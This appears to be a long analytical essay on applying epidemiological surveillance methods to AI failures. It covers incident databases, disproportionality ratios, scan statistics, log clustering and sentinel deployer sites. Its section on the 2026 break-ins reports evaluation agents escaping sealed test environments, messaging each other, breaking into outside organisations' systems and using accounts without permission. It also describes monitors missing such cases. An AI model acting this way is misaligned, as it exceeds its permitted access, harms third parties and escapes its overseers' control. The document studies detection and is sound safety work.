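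Abraham and colleagues date the overlap from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but they count 85. Their percentages fit 85, since 13 matching months are 15.3 percent of that total. The comparison may have started in February 2018 or run to January 2026, eleven months after the AIID data end. A later summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the kappa of 0.062 but does not explain the discrepancy. The error probably matters little, because 13 matches in 74 months would still be only 17.6 percent.

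### How much the small counts explain

The two sources disagreed in 72 of the 85 months. In 46 of those 72, the AIID series had the phase "no evidenced occurrence" because it had no incidents. The DMV series never has that phase, since California companies reported at least one collision every month, so those months could not match. In the other 39 months, the sources agreed 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. This agreement is better than the overall figure suggests, but still poor.

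Small counts also make the phases unstable. A month with one incident has a risk score of about 0.44. If the threshold for a high score is 0.3, that month is "unmitigated" unless incidents are rising, but at 0.5 it is "mitigated". The choice of threshold changes the phase of 26 months, a fifth of the full series. Abraham and colleagues give the threshold as 0.3, but their published totals match 0.5. The hidden Markov model also did not work properly on such small counts. The researchers gave it six states to match their six phases rather than choosing the number by fit.

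Even an unbiased database would correlate weakly with the DMV record if it were small enough. Suppose AIID recorded a random 7 percent of collisions, and collisions averaged 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5.5. AIID would then record an average of 0.7 a month, which is roughly realistic, and the expected correlation would be about 0.43. The actual correlation of 0.123 is so much lower that chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

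Mismatched case definitions probably explain some of the rest. The 75 incidents were not limited to California or to collisions. One involves the navigation app Waze and a wildfire, and another concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

Media attention may also contribute. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from 6–8 a month to almost none. The AIID risk score rose by 0.37 in the same period. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to press coverage, but it amounts to only about two extra incidents in six months and was not statistically significant.

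A direct test would be to delete DMV collisions at random until about 0.7 a month remained and reclassify the months. If the thinned record agreed with the full one no better than AIID did, small counts would be a sufficient explanation. If it agreed much better, the cause would be the way AIID collects incidents. The distinction makes little practical difference to an analyst who has only AIID, because its counts are small as a result of how few collisions it records. Pooling months into years would reduce the noise, but the analyst would learn of changes much later.

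### The rate per mile

The DMV also publishes mileage, which the researchers used to calculate an incident rate for December 2020 to November 2024. In those four years, AIID recorded 39 incidents and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was nearly flat. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month (p = 0.274). Over four years, that would be a large improvement of about 1.1 incidents per million miles, but the data are also compatible with a rise of about 0.9.

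Abraham and colleagues suggest that the number of incidents is due to more driving, not more dangerous driving. They could well be right, but these four years are weak evidence for it because the count did not rise. The calculation also divides incidents from several states by miles driven in California, and those miles come from testing reports, which may leave out commercial trips. The result does show no sign of a rising rate in this record, and Mengesha and colleagues found a falling rate in federal crash reports.

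The monthly count probably increased over the whole decade. One regression in the paper shows no significant trend (p = 0.775), while another shows a rise of 44 percent for every 37 months (p = 0.007). In both, the monthly count rises by about 0.006 incidents each month. The second is more believable because it is designed for counts and its p-value fits the variation in the data much better.

### Does expert reading do better?

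PELT found five change points in the DMV record and three in AIID, and two of the dates matched. Abraham and colleagues then read the AIID reports to see whether people could do better. They excluded incidents outside California and Tesla incidents, in which a human was supervising the car. They picked three events: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, an incident that marked Cruise's expansion in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023.

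| Change point in the DMV record | PELT on AIID | Expert reading of AIID |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Missed | Missed |
| February 2021 | Found | Missed |
| December 2021 | Missed | June 2022 |
| August 2023 | Missed | October 2023 |
| November 2024 | Found | Missed |

The ICML summary correctly concludes that expert reading finds boundaries that the statistics miss, but the reverse is also true. Each approach found two of the five boundaries, if a date six months late counts as a match. PELT also flagged a change in October 2022 that does not appear in the DMV record, and the experts' first event predates the DMV series.

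PELT's two matches are also weak evidence. Every change point it found in the two series falls a multiple of five months after January 2019, so the software probably tested only every fifth month. With about 14 possible dates, three picked at random would match at least two of the five official dates about a quarter of the time.

The readers had several advantages over the software. They had already analysed the DMV record, they knew the industry's history, and they removed irrelevant incidents before they began. This filtering may explain some of their success, and PELT might also have done better on the filtered incidents. There was no independent panel, and one of the paper's authors, Sean McGregor, founded the database.

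The readers also assumed that no company would make its cars more dangerous, so they interpreted a rise in incidents as a rise in driving. This assumption rules out changes that surveillance should be able to detect, such as a software update that makes a car worse. Abraham and colleagues accept that they identified changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

In a fairer test, several experts who had not seen the official record would independently date the changes from the reports. Mengesha and colleagues used blinded raters for a simpler task, deciding whether an incident matched a question about self-driving cars and injuries. The three human raters had an average kappa of only 0.56 with one another, so independent experts would probably disagree about phases too. The test should also cover more than one field. Driver-assistance systems would be a good choice because they have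 more incidents and federal rules require companies to report certain crashes.

### Deepfakes

AIID lists 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the study estimated exposure from stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers can star a project to bookmark it. It added up the stars of eight deepfake and voice-cloning projects, halving each star's weight every two years. A regression predicted the number of incidents from this index, Google searches and time. The risk signal is the difference between the actual number and the prediction.

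PELT found a lasting rise in this signal in March 2022. Over the next 43 months, the signal averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the mean of the whole series. The monthly figures imply that only about 14 of the 296 incidents came before the rise, so the five-year "dormant" period is based on very few cases.

Stars are a weak measure of use, since someone who makes a deepfake with a phone app adds none. The researchers also scaled the index from 10 to 100, so it could grow at most tenfold, while incidents rose from about 0.3 a month to 6.5. Some of the apparent rise in risk may therefore be growth in use that the index missed. They link the March 2022 date to the release of the face-swapping tools Roop and FaceFusion, which is doubtful because they credit Roop with a surge in 2023 in their own list of projects.

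#### A robust result can still be an artefact

Abraham and colleagues repeated the analysis with different half-lives, penalties, thresholds and regression settings. The shift from low to high risk persisted within the range they call stable, but its details were less robust. One rerun with the original two-year half-life put the break in September 2021. A lower penalty produced a final segment, starting in February 2025, in which the signal was almost back to its average because the star index had grown. That segment counts as "rare and mitigated" under the six-phase rules, although AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month in it, more than ever before.

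All of these checks use the same 296 incidents, so they cannot detect a change in how AIID collects them. If the number of deepfake incidents stayed constant, but from early 2022 journalists covered five times as many of them or editors accepted five times as many, PELT could find a permanent step under every reasonable setting. Google searches would correct for this only if they rose with the coverage, and they would not reflect a change in editorial rules.

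*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes how AIID's editors developed their guidelines over several years in response to new technologies and harms. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that AIID still constantly refines its criteria for accepting incidents. AIID also keeps adding older incidents, so rerunning the same analysis next year could give a different break.

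Mengesha and colleagues matched 13 AIID incidents to deepfake investment scams in 2024 and 21 in 2025, a 1.6-fold rise. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of every kind rose about 1.5-fold, from roughly 48,000 to 73,000. The similar growth is mildly reassuring about AIID's recent trend, but both figures come from years after the supposed break in March 2022. Deepfakes very probably did become more common after 2022, as the tools became better and easier to use, but the evidence for a sudden and permanent change that March is much weaker.

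The small early counts also undermine the paper's conclusions about policy. Abraham and colleagues report that deepfake risk fell sharply after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020, and take this as evidence that platform action works. They compared the three months before the change with the three months after. At the rate incidents were being recorded then, AIID would have had about one in each three-month period.

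### Classifying risks before good data exist

Officials often have to decide how to respond to a risk before anyone has measured it well, as they did with COVID-19, and better AI data could take a long time to arrive. McGregor argues that companies are reluctant to document harm because plaintiffs could use the records in court. A panel that has to choose a phase and explain its choice will probably make better decisions than officials who react to headlines.

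This defence is strongest when officials use a phase only to decide what to investigate, since a wrong choice then wastes some staff time. It is weaker when they use a phase to decide that they can monitor less closely. The researchers suggest that "no evidenced occurrence" may require only passive monitoring, but companies in California reported collisions in all 46 months with that label in AIID.

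A panel also needs an option for cases it cannot judge, but the six phases don't include one. Mengesha and colleagues have one in their framework, and they chose it for deepfake investment scams because they could not establish whether harm or exposure was rising faster.

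## Finding failure types nobody has defined

Incidence rates and CUSUM charts both require a definition of the failure being counted. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, so it had no series of counts in which to look for a change. Health agencies have the same problem with new diseases and unknown side effects. They search broad records for anything reported unusually often for one drug, or in one town during one week, before deciding what it is.

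### Comparing shares of reports

Drug regulators receive reports of suspected side effects, but the reports don't reveal how many people took each drug. Regulators therefore compare the mix of reports about one drug with the mix about all the others. This is called disproportionality analysis, and its simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). For AI, a model version can take the place of the drug. In this invented example, an analyst has 10,000 reports:

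| | This failure type | Other failures | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Other versions | 60 | 8,940 | 9,000 |

PRR = (30 / 1,000) / (60 / 9,000) = 3% / 0.67% = 4.5

The 95 percent interval is about 2.9 to 6.9. Evans, Waller and Davis described the ratio in 2001 and treated a drug and a side effect as a signal if the pair had at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how poorly chance explains the table) of at least 4. Here the statistic is about 55, so the pair easily qualifies.

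The calculation doesn't require knowing how much each version is used. If version A had ten times as many users, or if its users reported every kind of problem ten times as often, it would have 10,000 reports instead of 1,000, but the share would still be 3 percent.

The PRR can signal a problem but can't give a failure rate, because the 30 reports could come from ten thousand sessions or ten billion. The ratio also depends on the other failures. Suppose version A had as much use as the other versions combined and the same 60 reports of this failure, but half as many reports of everything else. Its PRR would be about 2, although the failure was no more common. A version that doubled every kind of failure would have a PRR of 1 for each of them.

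Publicity distorts the ratio when it affects reports of one failure type in only one version. Suppose version A would normally have 10 reports of this type, for a PRR of 1.5, and a news story about the failure in that version triples them to 30. The PRR would rise to 4.5 with no change in the model. A story that made users of every version more likely to report the failure would have little effect on the PRR.

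A surge of reports about another problem lowers the PRR, which drug safety analysts call masking. If version A also became slow and 4,000 people complained about that, the 30 reports would be 0.6 percent of version A's 5,000 reports, and the PRR would fall to 0.9. If analysts notice the surge, they can remove those reports and recalculate.

#### Small counts

With thousands of combinations to check, the highest ratios will mostly come from combinations with one or two reports. Bayesian shrinkage pulls such ratios towards 1, the value expected if nothing unusual is happening. One simple version, which the World Health Organization's drug monitoring centre in Uppsala uses on a logarithmic scale, adds a half to both the observed and the expected count:

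shrunk ratio = (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)

The expected count is the number of reports the combination would have if version and failure type were unrelated. In the example above, 90 of the 10,000 reports concern this failure, so the expected count for version A, which has 1,000 reports, is 9.

| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Shrunk ratio | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
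| 3 | 0.15 | 20 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 9 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

An analyst who investigates only combinations with a lower limit above 1 would ignore the single report and look into the other two. This rule is usually sensible, but it means waiting for a third case, and a single case of a severe failure may justify an investigation. Drug regulators keep short lists of reactions so serious that staff examine every report of them.

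Disproportionality analysis doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular failure in advance, but someone still has to code each report. Drug regulators use a medical dictionary with more than 20,000 terms for reactions and symptoms, but AI has no comparable dictionary. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that there are no standards for AI incidents, and they expect transparency efforts to be unreliable until standards exist.

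### Searching for clusters

A scan statistic is used to find a place and period with more cases than expected, without the analyst choosing either in advance. In the statistician Martin Kulldorff's version for disease maps, software draws circles of many sizes around every town and pairs each circle with time periods of many lengths. It scores every pair and keeps the highest score.

For AI, "place" can be a customer, a language, a tool that an agent uses, or a model version. Suppose a provider has 200 recorded failures from five weeks, 40 of them from the latest week. Sessions in Spanish that use a spreadsheet tool account for 20 of the 200. If place and time were unrelated, that group should have had 20 × 40 / 200, or 4, failures in the latest week. It had 12. The usual score for a group with c observed and E expected failures, out of C in total, is:

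score = c × ln(c / E) + (C − c) × ln((C − c) / (C − E))

The formula gives the Spanish spreadsheet sessions a score of 5.3. A much larger group with 60 failures where 45 were expected would score only 3.0, so the formula balances the size of a cluster against how extreme it is.

A search over thousands of groups will always find some that look unusual. The software therefore shuffles the dates of the 200 failures at random and repeats the whole search 999 times, recording the best score each time. If the best score from the real dates beats all 999, the probability of so strong a cluster arising anywhere by chance is about one in 1,000. This version of the method also needs no usage figures, because it calculates the expected counts from the failures themselves.

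AI customers aren't separated by distances the way places on a map are, so the analyst has to decide which groups belong together. Fifty customers, 20 languages, 30 tools and 10 versions make 300,000 combinations, nearly all of them empty if there are 200 failures. The analyst can instead arrange the categories as a tree, with snapshots under versions and versions under model families, and scan every branch, as vaccine safety researchers do with diagnoses. The scan can still find clusters only along dimensions recorded in the logs. If the logs don't include which tool an agent used, the failures caused by one faulty tool will be spread across all the customers who have it.

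### Grouping conversations by what they contain

Both methods start from events already recognised as failures. To find failures that nobody has recognised, a company can use software to group its raw logs by meaning. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. In Clio, a model summarised each conversation without private details, software grouped similar summaries, and a model named each group. Clio dropped small groups to protect privacy. In one test, Anthropic generated nearly 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. In real use, Clio exposed a network of accounts that produced search engine spam through requests that looked harmless individually.

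Recovering common topics is much easier than finding a rare failure. Suppose a system sorts a million conversations by topic into 1,000 groups, and 50 conversations share a new fault. If all 50 land in a single group of 1,000 conversations, they make up 5 percent of it, and the group's name will probably describe the other 95 percent. A fault such as inventing test results could turn up in any kind of programming, and the 50 conversations would then be scattered across many groups.

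Later work has therefore tended to group or read conversations by what went wrong. Sheahan's method at OpenAI, for example, starts from conversations in which the user's mood worsened. For agents, the UK AI Security Institute searched 6,390 transcripts of its own safety tests for faults in the tests and distinctive ways models failed. Grouping by apparent fault makes the 50 conversations more likely to be found, but it brings back part of the original problem because it relies on a model to identify apparent faults.

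#### Standard measures for every output

In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Kit Tempest-Walters proposes recording the same few measurements for every interaction. The precedent is cholesterol testing, where early results varied so much between laboratories that researchers could not compare populations until a CDC programme gave more than 500 laboratories a common reference method.

The proposal has eight fields. Three hold the expert's question, the AI's recommendation, and the AI's reasons. A fourth holds a grade for how much harm a wrong answer could do. Two more hold scores that a language model assigns for how well the recommendation fits the applicable policy and how well the evidence supports the reasons. The last two record whether the expert overrode the AI and what the expert chose instead. In the paper's lending example, the AI rejects a mortgage because the applicant has a short employment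 history. That may follow the bank's policy, but research finds that a short history only weakly predicts default once income is stable, so the evidence score is low and the case goes to a person.

If hospitals or banks did this for all their interactions, they would have the denominator that incident reports lack, and could compare any model, task or department with the rest. But the proposal is still mostly a plan. In a small trial on published data, the judge gave reproducible scores across two runs, but a judge with a consistent bias would too. Tempest-Walters acknowledges that using one opaque model to grade another is circular, and leaves the link between scores and real outcomes to future work.

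The design also limits which failures it could discover. It requires a body of evidence, a written policy and an accountable expert, which excludes most chatbot use. Its fields describe recommendations, so there is no obvious place to record what an agent did before giving its answer, and the most serious new failures of 2026 were actions of this kind.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers learned that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Although these failures did not occur in public use, they are relevant here because the companies searched old logs for something they had not been looking for before.

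The first recognised case, which epidemiologists call the index case, was OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were meant to stay isolated reached the internet, exchanged messages, and around 11 July got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI followed on 19 July, and the company disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

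Anthropic searched its own test logs for models that had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had so far reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

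| Case | When it happened | When somebody recognised it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | First unauthorised messages 12 May, break-in around 11 July | 16–20 July | Security monitoring at both companies |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 24 July | Search of old logs |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | August | Further search of old logs |
| Google, three incidents | May | Late July, at the latest | Notice from the test provider |
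| UK AI Security Institute, 19 events | From 25 July | 28 July | Live monitoring |

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) is the source for the Google dates. The company confirmed the incidents only in September. Fortune (2026) reported in early August that Meta had confirmed a similar case. METR (2026), however, found no evidence in an initial scan of its own evaluations that any agent had hacked a third party.

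Anthropic's four incidents, Google's three, Meta's case and one of OpenAI's all occurred in tests built by the same company, Irregular. Each developer had only a few bad runs, so the connection would have been obvious only to someone who pooled them and treated the test provider as the "place". Similarly, investigators traced the 1955 polio vaccine outbreak to one manufacturer. A scan could not have revealed the connection in May because nobody had yet recorded any cases.

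#### What the definition added

Anthropic found in a day what had gone unnoticed for three months, probably in part because it now had a definition of what to look for. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitors also flag most of the legitimate activity in such tests. A monitor that checked whether a model was attacking a computer would flag most of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, because attacking a computer was the assignment. Checking whether the computer was a real one outside the test separates the six cases from the rest.

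But much of the routine detection was missing. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. Anthropic concedes that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and using forbidden internet access. The managers who dealt with a related outage in July did not know what those observations meant. In that case, people had the evidence but no agreed category for it, so it did not reach anyone who would have acted.

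The UK AI Security Institute's case is the best evidence that live detection can work without an exact definition of the failure. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after a test began, and that staff contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI's disclosure was a week old by then, so the staff may have been more alert than usual.

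#### How complete the searches were

Anthropic knew what to look for, but its first search missed a case because it left out a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (1.9 percent) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

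Finding four out of four is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47 percent, and Anthropic designed the search with those four in mind. The result is still fairly strong evidence that there are not many more similar break-ins in those logs, but this evidence does not extend to milder cases. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) said its own review was finding a few accounts on outside services that its models had used without permission, some during other evaluations.

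In late August, outside researchers also discovered more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had apparently left on a public programming site in May and June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*).

Further study also changed how Anthropic classified the incidents. In July it thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models had been told that everything they could reach was simulated. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. An analyst who sorted the incidents by cause in July would have had to re-sort them six weeks later.

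Retrospective searches make trends hard to read. None of these break-ins were disclosed before July, and then a cluster was disclosed in about ten weeks. But the break-ins themselves date back to January, and the peak in disclosures mainly reflects when companies looked. The total also depends on what counts as one incident. Irregular describes the later disclosures as the same underlying issue from a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents.

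Analysts could then look for what the cases had in common. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its evaluation. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one, which suggests that impossible assignments contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task cannot be done.

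All of this required stored logs. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, finds gaps in the laws on reporting such incidents and recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests keeping logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system, and information about the tools the agent used.

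### Testing a system that looks for the unexpected

A provider can test a discovery system by planting faults. One team adds artificial conversations containing a new fault to real logs, and another team runs the system without knowing what the fault is. The number of planted conversations should vary from fault to fault, because a method that finds a group of 1,000 similar conversations may miss a group of 10. If the system finds 14 of 20 planted faults, its true success rate for faults of that kind is probably between 46 and 88 percent. Faults that nobody would think to plant may well be harder to find.

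Past episodes make more realistic tests, but hindsight can easily bias the results. OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But it had used lessons from that incident to improve the monitors, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform in the next unexpected incident. Anthropic also ran newer monitors on its first three incidents. One type, which reviews the model's reasoning after the fact, missed the incident that worried the company most because the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. A fairer test would use the monitoring system as it was before an episode and feed it the logs in order.

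Such a test should report both the number of episodes found and the number of false signals per month. If four new failure types appear in a year and a system issues 30 signals a month, at most one signal in 90 will lead to a new type, and the staff who investigate them may stop trying. OpenAI's post gives a lead time for its monitors but no count of false alerts.

A detection system's lead time has to be measured against the date when people noticed the failure without it. Users' complaints about Claude jumped 24 days after the first bug appeared in August 2025, so a system that needed a week of logs could have alerted Anthropic more than two weeks earlier. The same system would have been too slow to help with the sycophantic GPT-4o, which OpenAI began to fix after three days.

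## Sentinel sites for AI deployments

The staff of a hospital or software company that uses an AI system often know what its output should have been, so they can recognise failures that the provider and the newspapers would miss. An agency could recruit a few dozen such deployers to count failures carefully, as influenza programmes recruit clinics to count cases. Each sentinel site has a known population or amount of use, applies the same case definition as the other sites, and commits to looking for every case and reporting what it finds, even when it finds none. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (Jamison, Breman, Measham and colleagues, 2006) calls sentinel systems excellent for detecting large problems but warns that they can miss rare events, such as the first cases of a new disease.

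### How influenza networks count

About 4,000 outpatient providers report to ILINet, the American network for tracking influenza-like illness, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*. Each week they report how many patients had a fever of at least 100°F with a cough or sore throat, and the total number of visits for any reason. In the 2024–25 season they reported more than 124 million visits.

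A site's duties are modest. In its *Influenza-like Illness Surveillance Network (ILINet) FAQs*, the West Virginia Department of Health asks providers to re-enrol each year, report by noon every Tuesday, and send two specimens a week to the state laboratory. In return, providers get free test kits, up to 100 doses of vaccine and a CDC certificate.

These are some of the weekly totals from CDC's *Percentage of Visits for Influenza-Like-Illness Reported by ILINet*:

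| Week of 2025 | Visits for influenza-like illness | All visits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41,344 | 2,655,015 | 1.6% |
| 47 | 65,507 | 2,638,249 | 2.5% |
| 48 | 68,779 | 2,269,476 | 3.0% |
| 50 | 108,874 | 2,592,622 | 4.2% |

Between weeks 47 and 48, visits for influenza-like illness rose by 5 percent, but their share of all visits rose by 22 percent. Week 48 included Thanksgiving, when people put off routine appointments, and total visits fell by 14 percent. A software team could see a similar jump in its coding agent's failure rate if it gave the agent only urgent, difficult work over a holiday.

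CDC compares the national share with a baseline of 3.1 percent, which is the average for weeks with little influenza over the past three seasons, plus two standard deviations. Regional baselines run from 2.0 percent around Iowa and Kansas to 4.5 percent in New York and New Jersey. A week at 4 percent would be above the baseline in Kansas but below it in New York, so a site's own history is usually a better comparison than the national average.

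#### What the data can be generalised to

ILINet measures the share of visits to participating providers that are for flu-like illness. It leaves out sick people who stay at home and includes patients whose fever and cough come from viruses other than influenza. CDC also warns that the sites may over-represent some groups within a state. The data are good evidence of when a flu season starts and how it compares with recent ones, but not of how many people are infected.

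Calculating an infection rate requires a count of the people a site serves. CDC has this count for a separate hospital network, whose counties contain about 34 million people. England's network of family doctors covered 17.6 million people, or 31 percent of the population, by October 2021, according to *The Impact of Point-of-Care Testing for Influenza on Antimicrobial Stewardship (PIAMS)*. The exact population covered by many other European networks is unknown, according to *Mortality, morbidity and health in developed societies*.

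The choice of sites can matter more than their number. Souty and Boëlle (2016), in *Improving incidence estimation in practice-based sentinel surveillance networks*, simulated influenza epidemics in France and estimated their size from different sets of general practitioners (GPs):

| GPs in the network | Average error in estimated incidence |
|---|---|
| 300 at random | +4% |
| The 301 real volunteers | +10% |
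| 300 placed to cover as many people as possible | +33% |
| One in each of 96 administrative centres | −24% |
| GPs in areas with many doctors | −37% |
| GPs in areas with few doctors | +164% |

The errors arise because a GP in an area with few doctors sees more influenza patients, but the usual estimate treats all GPs in a region as interchangeable. The maximum-coverage network was within reach of 79 percent of the population and still did worse than the volunteers. Weighting each GP's cases by the local density of doctors made every estimate more accurate. AI sentinel sites would need similar weights, for example by sector and size.

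### A design for AI

Each sector needs its own case definition, and reviewers need something to check the AI's output against. Some possibilities:

| Site | Uses to log | Failure to count | What the reviewer checks against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Visit notes drafted by AI | A drug, dose or diagnosis that nobody mentioned | Recording of the visit |
| Court | AI summaries of filings | A misstated claim or an invented citation | The filing and the law reports |
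| School | Tutoring sessions | A wrong answer taught as correct | A teacher's own solution |
| Call centre | Calls and chats handled by AI | A promise that company policy rules out | The written policy |
| Software team | Agent tasks with permission to change files | Deletion of data the user wanted to keep | Version history and the user's request |

Few sites could review every use, so each would commit itself to reviewing every session in a random sample. A month's work would have four steps:

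1. Software logs every use, with the date, the type of task and the model version.
2. At the end of the month, software picks 200 sessions at random. Staff have no say in the choice.
3. A trained reviewer applies the case definition to each session and records whether anyone caught the failure before it did harm.
4. The site reports total uses, sessions reviewed and failures found, separately for each model version. It also lists failures that staff noticed outside the sample, but keeps them out of the rate.

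Some clinics in influenza programmes test the first two patients of the day. WHO's *Global Epidemiological Surveillance Standards for Influenza* warns that this skews the results, because different kinds of patient come at different times, and recommends taking, say, every fifth or tenth eligible patient instead.

The harm field in step 3 matters because people often make up for an AI's mistakes. Epic's sepsis tool missed 1,709 cases at Michigan Medicine, but *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* notes that 1,030 of those patients still received antibiotics in time. Recording both the AI's error and whether it caused harm would also provide near-miss data on AI. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting such data, although other high-risk industries routinely do so.

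#### Who would run it, and at what cost

Reviewing 200 sessions a month at five minutes each takes about 17 hours. Thirty sites would need 500 hours a month, or between three and four full-time reviewers. Long agent runs could easily take half an hour each, which would raise the total to 3,000 hours and 20 reviewers. A central team should also reread some sessions from every site, since a hospital has reasons to overlook its own failures. West Virginia's clinics already send specimens to a state laboratory, and an AI site could send the central team a few transcripts with the names removed.

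A health ministry could run the hospital sites, and a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could run those in software companies. AI providers should not run the sites, but they would have to tell them when a model changes. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper and strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest. They also want incident reporting to cover the whole deployment chain. Sentinel sites could help with open-weight models, whose failures the developers often cannot see.

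### How many sites?

Suppose a failure affects only a share q of deployers, perhaps those that connect the model to one brand of records software. The chance that n randomly chosen sites include at least one affected deployer is:

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

| Share of deployers affected | Chance that 30 sites include one | Sites needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
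| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 14% | 598 |

Reviewers at an affected site can also miss the failure because they read only a sample of sessions. If it occurs in 1 percent of sessions at affected sites, a sample of 200 has an 87 percent chance of containing it, which lowers the chance that 30 sites find it in a given month from 45 to 41 percent. Reading more sessions would help a little, but it can't reveal the failure if none of the 30 sites is affected.

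#### Many small sites or a few large ones

The next table shows three ways to divide 6,000 monthly reviews among sites, all for the same failure. The last column gives the 500 hours of reading plus an assumed 10 hours of administration per site.

| Design | Chance of finding the failure in a month | Equivalent number of independent reviews | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 sites, 40 reviews each | 63% | 4,300 | 2,000 |
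| 30 sites, 200 reviews each | 41% | 2,000 | 800 |
| 6 sites, 1,000 reviews each | 11% | 550 | 560 |

The third column matters for estimating an average rate. Sessions from the same site resemble one another, so another session from a heavily sampled site adds less information than one from a new site. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of reviews by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of reviews per site and ρ is the correlation between sessions at the same site, here 0.01. Thirty failures in 6,000 reviews across 30 sites give an estimated rate of 0.5 percent, with a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.8 percent.

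Many small sites are better on both statistical measures, but they cost much more to run. For a failure that occurs equally often everywhere, only the total number of reviews affects the chance of finding it. WHO says there is no ideal number of influenza sites. It advises countries to start with one or a few and expand only if those work well, which seems right for AI too. Careless reviewing at a site adds errors that the formulas in this section would not correct.

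#### Random or high-risk sites

An agency could instead choose deployers where it expects failures. Suppose a tenth of deployers are high-risk, and two types of failure each affect 2 percent of all deployers. The first affects 15 percent of the high-risk group, while the second never occurs in that group.

| Choice of 30 sites | Includes the concentrated failure | Includes the other failure |
|---|---|---|
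| All random | 45% | 45% |
| All high-risk | 99% | 0% |
| Half random, half high-risk | 94% | 26% |

The mixed design is probably the best of the three for an agency that has some idea where the risks are but doesn't fully trust that idea. The agency could use the random half to estimate the overall rate and the other half mainly to find failures. An agency that used only high-risk sites and forgot to correct for this would conclude that the concentrated failure affected 15 percent of deployers instead of 2 percent.

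The sites also need to differ from one another. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* recommends choosing hospitals with different patients, routines and resources. It describes a model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems, where 34.2 and 1.2 percent of the images showed the disease. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.931 on new images from those systems but 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking the first two systems' images by their source alone would have scored 0.861, and the model had partly learned to recognise that source, a shortcut neither system could have discovered from its own patients.

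### The nearest existing arrangements

The outside evaluation of Epic's sepsis tool had all three features. It covered a known number of hospital stays, applied one definition of sepsis and counted every case, including those the tool missed. But it was limited to one hospital system and ran only from December 2018 to October 2019. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* notes that no standing body was comparing results across hospitals when the tool spread, and proposes sentinel sites to fill that gap.

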